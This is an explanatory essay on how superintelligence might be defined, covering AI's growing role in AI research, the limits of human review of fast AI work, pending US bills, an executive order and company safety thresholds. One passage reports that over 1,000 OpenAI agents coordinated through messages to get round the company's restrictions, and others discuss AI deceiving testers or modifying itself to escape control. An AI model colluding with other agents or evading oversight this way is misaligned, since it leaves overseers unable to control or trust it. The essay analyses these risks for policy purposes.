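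If scores on the Riemann proof kept rising with more study, the specialists had mainly lacked time. If the human-written explanation produced much higher scores for the same hours of study, they had lacked good teaching. If scores levelled off at about 40% with every explanation, while the same people reached 90% on the human proof, the most likely cause would be a lasting limit on what they could understand. Researchers could then repeat the test with explanations that required readers to hold fewer ideas in mind at once. If scores then levelled off at a higher point, the limit probably came from working memory, and a better explanation or a memory aid might still overcome it.

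If each participant spent 1,000 hours on the Riemann proof alone, the experiment would take 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. Mathematicians will put much of that time into the proof anyway, so a less time-consuming study could record how long they take to pass such a test as better explanations appear. If the time fell from 1,000 hours to 100 over a few years, most of the original difficulty would have come from the way the proof was explained.

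## Does skill at designing AI show greater intelligence?

Under the successor definition, a system is smarter than us if it designs more capable AI than people can. No company appears to have run a contest between an AI and a human research team to see which designs the more capable AI. The evidence, most of it from Anthropic, is about how much of the work AI does inside the companies that build it. Even if an AI won such a contest, people could disagree about whether it was more intelligent in general or just very good at one profession.

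### How much of the work Claude does

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the six-level scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic uses to rate its AI research and development. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved.

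Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so it would be good for outsiders to repeat them. "Leads" describes how Claude carries out a task once it has the prompt, so Claude could lead every task at the company while people still decided which tasks were worth doing.

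Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each model it releases. Claude starts with a program for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, without failing any of the tests that check its results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A researcher with a month would presumably get further, so the test doesn't compare Claude with the best that people can do. Still, speeding up training code is part of designing a successor, and Claude has become very good at it.

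That test fixes the goal and the score in advance. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem from AI safety research, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

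If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long. So the experiment is better evidence that the agents were cheap, at about $22.50 an hour, than that they thought better than the researchers. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that matter for building a successor.

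Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step was judged better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

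Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researchers chose well. The improvement over five months is more informative, although with only 129 moments each figure could easily be off by 8 points. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

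OpenAI has less to show in public but has set a date. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### From faster work to faster progress

People who use AI at work often say it makes them several times faster. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. In informal Slack polls in October about the company's best internal model, the average answer was about 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR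 (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In METR's experiment in early 2025, open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In a follow-up with late-2025 AI, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The benefit may have been larger, since the experiment missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

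| Who or what | Estimated speed-up | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls |
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | About 4 times | Poll of 130 people |
| People in METR's survey, spring 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times, by value | Survey |
| Open-source programmers, late 2025 | About 1.2 times | Experiment |
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | About 1.9 times | Benchmark scores |

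The rows cover different people, AI systems and dates, so they don't contradict one another. Only the last row is about how fast AI itself improves.

A researcher could be 12 times faster while her company's models improve only twice as fast, because the parts of the job that don't speed up come to take most of the time, as Amdahl's law would predict. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for people. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Presumably Anthropic would never have spent that much of an engineer's time on it.

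Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could get done.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. On that index, the rate of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that the company hasn't released.

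The doubling depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. A single year of data can't show whether later models will keep up the new pace.

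### Better design or more compute?

A successor may be more capable because its developer trained it with more compute, even if nobody improved its design. Researchers often combine compute and design improvements into *effective compute*, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If a new algorithm needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute doubles even though the computers haven't changed.

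Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The first two multiply to nearly 4, so effective compute grows about 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

share due to algorithms = log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44.

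A twelvefold increase is about 3.6 doublings, 2 from hardware and about 1.6 from algorithms. Crediting the whole increase to better design would more than double design's real share, which is about 44%. That share is uncertain, since Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would raise it to 56%.

This was an open question when Mythos Preview appeared in the spring and did better than the trend predicted. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it might have increased its training compute unusually sharply. METR has since seen Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

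If that's right, design may have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose Anthropic's compute had been growing 4 times a year and its algorithms improving 3 times a year, so that effective compute grew 12 times a year. Suppose also that its benchmark index rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144 times a year. With compute still growing fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36 times a year, which is about 3.3 times as many doublings as before. Anthropic's true growth rates aren't public, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that when compute grows steadily, the index can understate a change in the speed of design.

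METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which is a share of the increase in pace, not of the whole pace. If the pace has doubled, for example, AI supplies about 40% of the present pace, and people and compute supply the rest. Anthropic also told METR that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The successor definition compares an AI's designs with what people could design, and the work of a team of people with AI assistants doesn't show what either could design alone.

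A company could try to separate the effect of design from that of compute by training four systems, using last year's design and this year's, each with last year's compute and this year's. If the new design improved results by the same amount at both levels of compute, the company could credit that amount to design and the rest of the improvement to compute. If the new design helped only at the higher level, the improvement could not be divided uniquely between the two.

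### Returns to research effort

Once AI does most AI research, better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a simple way to think about this.

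In one thought experiment, a single AI writes one research paper a month on a fixed set of computers. Each time the AI's efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so there is one copy at first, then two, then four. If the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months. Research gets harder in the second case too, but progress speeds up because the number of copies grows faster than the difficulty.

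Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number *r*, the *returns to research effort*. It is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles, where "software doubles" means that AI can do twice as much thinking on the same hardware. To double software once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Since there are also twice as many AI researchers as during the last doubling,

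time for this doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2.

The ratio is 1 when *r* is 1, and progress is then exponential. Progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Days for each of the first five doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | Fizzles, after a 32-fold improvement in about ten months |
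| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | Accelerates |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | Accelerates very quickly |

Even the fizzle would be a dramatic year.

Estimates of *r* come from periods when people did the research. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, after allowing for improvements that these studies leave out. That allowance is a judgement, and the image recognition range includes values above and below 1, so sustained acceleration is plausible, but the data don't show that it is probable.

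The main objection is that compute was growing throughout those periods, and some of the progress may be due to the experiments it made possible. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that doubling the researchers alone raises useful effort by only 41%. With *r* at 1.4 and a fixed number of experiments, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the last, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

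Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers could run more of them. If the number of experiments doubled along with the number of AI researchers, progress in the illustration would accelerate again. They concede that this may not happen if researchers can only learn something useful from experiments on ever larger models. Much of the disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large systems. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, but not all, from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute, which gives their side some support.

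Training takes time as well. If each new model needs three months of training, better research can't produce a new generation every week unless it also speeds up training. *r* has to fall eventually, because a fixed set of computers has limited capacity. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and note that growth in finite systems usually levels off in an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where growth would start to level off, and it could be far above human ability.

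We can't work out *r* from the doubling that METR measured, because a company that gives all its engineers a good assistant could speed up once and then continue at the new pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors unaided, less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

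### One profession or general ability?

If AI does become better than people at designing AI, the best reason to call it smarter in general is that research uses so many different abilities. The system Eth and Davidson have in mind could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Such workers read papers, write code, plan experiments, notice when a result looks wrong and decide when to give up on an idea. The last two require the same kind of judgement that a good doctor or engineer needs. It would be strange if a system could do all of this for AI but was hopeless at everything else.

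However, AI research is unusually easy to automate. Experiments run on computers and often finish in hours, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Many results are numbers that a program can check, as in Anthropic's training-code test, so a developer can give a model extensive practice and grade it automatically. AI companies also have detailed records of their own staff doing the job, and more reason to automate it than to automate an unrelated field such as archaeology. AI could therefore overtake people at AI research long before it overtakes them at work where feedback is slow or subjective.

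Anthropic makes an argument that supports this second view, perhaps without meaning to. Some object that Claude lacks good judgement about what to research, but Anthropic says AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Mostly, it says, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. This is a reasonable argument that AI research could be automated soon. But if it's right, designing better AI takes less insight than we thought, so an AI's ability to do it is weaker evidence of general intelligence.

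Anthropic expects that models' judgement may improve, as did other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. An AI that consistently chose better research directions than the best human researchers would be much stronger evidence of general ability, because nobody can score those choices automatically and they can take years to prove right or wrong. The acceleration METR has measured so far is mostly on tasks with clear answers.

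A fairly narrow system could in principle design a successor that beats people at nearly everything. Its skill at designing AI would then be a good sign that broadly superior AI was coming, but poor evidence that the designer itself was broadly superior. The skill might not even be a good sign of what was coming if the designer could only improve what it could measure, because its successors might score ever higher on benchmarks without getting better at things that are hard to measure, such as diplomacy.

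On balance, current results show that Claude is far better than people at some parts of AI research and a useful assistant in most of the rest, but this does not make it smarter than us in general. A system that did all of AI research, including deciding what to work on, would need quite general abilities, though it could still be worse than people at many things AI companies never need to do.

### What would settle it

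Much better data would help show how far AI designs AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several things for companies to track, including how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes on capital, such as computers, instead of staff.

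The spending share is hard to interpret, because it rises when AI replaces researchers but also when a company buys more chips to train a bigger model. How researchers spend their time is a more useful measure. If they stopped writing code and only chose between experiments, AI would have taken over the engineering. If they then stopped choosing experiments too, and the models kept improving as fast, people would have little left to do. Companies could also help estimate *r* by publishing how long each doubling of software efficiency took with a fixed amount of compute. In the table above, the fourth doubling takes 74 days if *r* is 0.7 and 17 days if *r* is 1.4.

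To test whether skill at designing AI is general, researchers could take two copies of the same model and train one on AI research and the other on something unrelated, such as tax law, with equal compute. They would then test both on work that neither had practised, such as planning a survey of a rare bird or settling a dispute between neighbours. If the copy trained on AI research did clearly better, its new skill would depend a lot on general ability. If it improved only at AI research, we would have reason to think that an AI could become the world's best AI designer while remaining a specialist.

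## What the choice of definition changes for oversight, law and company safety policy

An AI that designed better AI than any human team, but could do little else, would meet the successor definition but not the breadth definition. Its supervisors would need to know which of their safeguards still worked, because each kind of superiority weakens a different one. A law or company policy written for one kind may therefore do little about the others.

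### What supervisors lose

A fast system leaves too little time to review its work. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions an hour, two of them harmful, and a supervisor needs five minutes to check one. She can check 12 an hour, or 1.2%. If she picks them at random, her chance of catching at least one of the 16 harmful actions in an eight-hour day is about 18%.

She can still judge any action she has time to review, so the obvious remedy is to make the system wait for her approval before it does anything hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending money. She could check the rest later from a log. But waiting slows the work. By Amdahl's law, if human checks made up 5% of a project's original time, the whole project could go at most 20 times faster, however fast the system is. A company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to cut the checks.

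OpenAI had a problem of this kind in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 of the company's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round its restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Reading 50,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 400 hours. The messages the senator's office quotes are in plain English, so OpenAI probably had more trouble noticing and reading them than understanding them.

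If people can't follow a system's thinking, extra time may not help them judge its work. Suppose one plan in ten is dangerous. A reviewer who understands the plans approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the dangerous ones, so about 2.3% of the plans she approves are dangerous. If she can't understand the plans and approves 90% of the dangerous ones, that figure rises to 9.5%, barely below the 10% expected with no reviewer. She could rely on a proof checker or a trial where one exists. She could also ask a second AI to review the plans, but she would need a reason to trust it.

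When an AI designs its successors, people have to vouch for systems they didn't design. Human designers can usually tell a safety team why they chose each part. With an AI designer, the team would have only the AI's explanation and the team's own tests, and would have to start again with every generation. If each generation had an independent 99% chance of keeping some safety property, the chance of the property surviving would be about 90% over ten generations and 61% over fifty. Testing each generation would catch some of the failures, but if the AI also wrote the tests, the same mistake could end up in both the design and the tests.

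If AI outperforms people across a broad range of work, people could lose the option of switching a system off and doing the work themselves. They would still have that option at first, because people can do a job competently even when an AI does it better. A hospital whose diagnostic system failed could go back to relying on its doctors, who would make more mistakes but still treat most patients. It would lose that option once the doctors had left or lost their skills, or once it depended on treatments that no doctor could plan.

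These losses can occur separately. The copies of Claude that translated Bun worked far too fast for anyone to read every line, but a test suite could check the result, and human programmers could have done the job more slowly. A system that produced one incomprehensible proof a year would leave mathematicians with plenty of time and all their other skills. A system that specialized in AI design would change nothing for doctors and lawyers, and its owners could keep using the last system that people designed. A system could also outperform people at nearly everything while working at a human pace and explaining its work well.

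A rule requiring 30 days of human review before each release would help a lot with a system that was merely fast, but much less with one that the reviewers couldn't understand.

### The 2025 statement and the two bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is the breadth definition with a very demanding reference class, because an important kind of task would be an exception if even one person still did it better.

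The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, counts an AI as superintelligent if it has three characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. The AI must at least match people in most domains, be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The first requirement is looser than one that an AI surpass people in every domain, but the other two make the definition stricter.

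The third condition resembles the successor definition, but a system that designed excellent new models without modifying itself might not meet it. A system could also modify itself to escape control without becoming more capable. Because all three conditions have to hold, a system that only answered questions might fall outside the definition even if it outperformed people at everything.

Falling outside S. 2938's definition of superintelligence would have little immediate effect, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence and its main duties depend on compute. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and what to do about it, including nationalisation as an option.

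Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence, and they changed its scope within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted AI as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks. Their press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, also describes the bill's text as covering systems that outperform people, not ones that equal them.

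The difference between the two wordings is large. A system exactly as good as people at everything would have met the earlier wording but not the later one. A system that beat people in 30 domains out of 100 might also have met only the earlier wording, since 30 is arguably a broad range but clearly isn't most.

Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. This criterion doesn't depend on intelligence, because a narrow system that designed a sufficiently deadly virus might qualify. It comes closer to what people worry about than any of the four definitions, but regulators would have to use smaller, safer experiments to infer what a system could do to the world.

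Neither bill's definition of superintelligence includes speed or comprehension. S. 2938 comes closest to comprehension in its separate definition of loss of control, which covers behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

The ban's supporters also want to stop AI from taking over its own development. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and he said in the press release that it would halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar describes a ban on systems that show these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification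 as a warning sign for the new Department of AI to watch for. Depending on which account is right, a company whose model has once deceived a tester could face a ban or only monitoring.

Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027 unless somebody reintroduces them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump opposes such limits and could veto them. A narrower proposal may have a better chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would make the successor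 definition a trigger for inspection, so nobody would have to decide whether the AI was smarter than people in general.

### When "Super Intelligence" means all AI

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). For now the new term keeps the old term's legal meaning, which is broad enough to include spam filters. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

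The order changes no statute and puts no obligations on companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It did give the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition reflecting the abilities of today's most advanced systems. The order doesn't say whether the proposal should be public, and nobody appears to have published one by the start of December. Only Congress could enact the definition. Trump has said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, as The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports, though the agency hadn't explained how.

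The table compares the words that matter most in each text.

| Text | Operative words | Closest definition | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Breadth | Call for a conditional ban, with no legal force |
| S. 2938 | "match or exceed" people in "most domains or tasks", plus autonomy and possible self-modification | Breadth, with a condition close to successor design | Inform testing and advice to Congress |
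| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | "match or exceed" people in a "broad range of domains or tasks", or able to disempower humanity | Breadth, or danger alone | Ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | "exceeds" people in "most domains", or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Breadth, or danger alone | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Executive Order 14434 | The existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence" | None of the four | Change the wording of federal documents |

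If Congress passed the ban while the order stood, one branch of government would be promoting "super intelligence" even though building "artificial superintelligence" would be punishable by prison. A court would use the definition in the Act, but the public would find it harder to tell the two terms apart.

### One model, two verdicts

The texts differ widely in how they classify Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in the spring of 2026. Under the executive order, it is Super Intelligence because it makes recommendations and decisions for objectives that people set. This test is easy to apply, but it also covers much simpler software, such as chess programs and satnavs.

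Mythos Preview isn't superintelligent under the 2025 statement, which requires an AI to outperform everyone at essentially every cognitive task. The gaps in its judgement and in its ability to learn after training rule that out, and its superhuman speed at rewriting training code can't make up for them.

The bills are harder to apply because neither definition specifies which humans it means. Mythos Preview might well outperform a median adult on written work in most domains, depending on who chose the domains, but it probably wouldn't outperform the best specialists in most of them. For a company facing the Sanders–Casar ban, the choice of comparison could determine whether it has committed a crime.

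S. 2938's other two conditions make the model less likely to meet the bill's definition, but don't rule it out. METR's time horizon for the model suggests that it can do very long software tasks, but doesn't measure how long it can run unsupervised. Claude has improved training code when researchers asked it to, which falls short of independently changing itself to escape control. But the bill requires only that an AI could "potentially" do this, and nobody has said how much potential is enough.

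### Company thresholds for AI research

Three leading AI companies have written the successor definition, or something close to it, into their safety policies. These policies set thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research and development, and the companies are supposed to take stronger precautions when a model reaches one. The companies revise the policies often, so any quotation from them should include the date of the version quoted.

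| Policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Same, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
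| Same, automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025, lower threshold | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| Same, higher threshold | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, in one year |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams in critical fields, including AI |

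In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic changed the comparison from one junior employee to whole teams of leading researchers, which makes sense because teams build AI. The company also dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its thresholds may change too.

Some of these thresholds depend on whether AI can replace researchers, and others on how much it speeds up their work. Only the first kind is close to the successor definition. A company could make progress five times faster with AI assistants while people still made every important design decision. It could also replace every researcher and go no faster than before, if chips or training time limited its progress.

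Companies mostly measure replacement with tasks taken from real research. OpenAI has tested models on code changes that its engineers made and on research problems that delayed major projects by at least a day. Google DeepMind has used METR's RE-Bench. Anthropic has used timed engineering tasks and has also asked its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Such tests can reasonably show that a model is far from a threshold, but they are less useful near it, because a model can pass every short task and still be unable to do the job.

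Acceleration is hard to measure because the result depends on which years are used as the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so its threshold of two years' progress in one meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress has nearly doubled in speed. Doubling a pace of 35-fold a year would reach the threshold, but if the pace before the speed-up was only the 12-fold a year estimated for the whole field, doubling it would give 144-fold growth, well short of the threshold.

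Evidence of acceleration also comes late. If progress became five times faster and OpenAI waited three months to be sure that it would last, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Its policy deals with this partly by offering the superhuman researcher as an alternative, earlier sign, but that isn't much use until someone specifies how to recognise such a researcher.

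### Precise thresholds and broad wording

Precise definitions matter most when penalties are severe. People who could go to prison for 20 years for building something should be able to find out beforehand whether they are building it. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand. A company charged under the Sanders–Casar bill would ask which humans and which domains the law meant, and the prosecutor wouldn't have a good answer.

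Compute is the easiest criterion to define precisely. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A company can calculate the total in advance, and an inspector can check it from the number of chips and the running time. The Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI would apply from 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan, and S. 2938's testing duty would apply from 10²⁶.

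But compute is only a proxy for intelligence, and the relationship between them changes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. A developer could then build it while staying well below S. 2938's threshold. Under that bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it before it took effect. A developer could also deliberately stop just below the threshold, which is much harder to do with a broad phrase like "most domains".

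Broad wording also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. A ban on large training runs alone would miss a superintelligence assembled from many small models. Legislators use broad terms such as "reasonable care" in other laws, and courts gradually make them more exact by deciding cases. This works less well for superintelligence, because the first case might arise only after someone had built a system that nobody could control.

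A better approach is to match the severity of the consequences to the precision of the test. A crude compute limit is good enough to trigger testing, since a false alarm wastes some of a company's time and money. The test results could then trigger a pause, and lawmakers could reserve prison for people who ignored an explicit order to stop. S. 2938 already includes the first of these steps. Testers could still use the broad definition to decide what to look for, but prison sentences would not depend on the meaning of "most".

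Lawmakers could also base thresholds on how well the safeguards work instead of on what the AI can do. A company might have to restrict a system once its staff could no longer check every irreversible action in advance. Auditors could plant 100 known errors in the system's work and require reviewers to find at least 80, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own. A team independent of both the developer and the designing AI could write the safety tests for an AI-designed successor before it went into use. Hospitals and power companies could run for a few days each year without their AI systems. If they couldn't, people would already be unable to take over from the AI, even if it was still some way from outperforming them at nearly everything.
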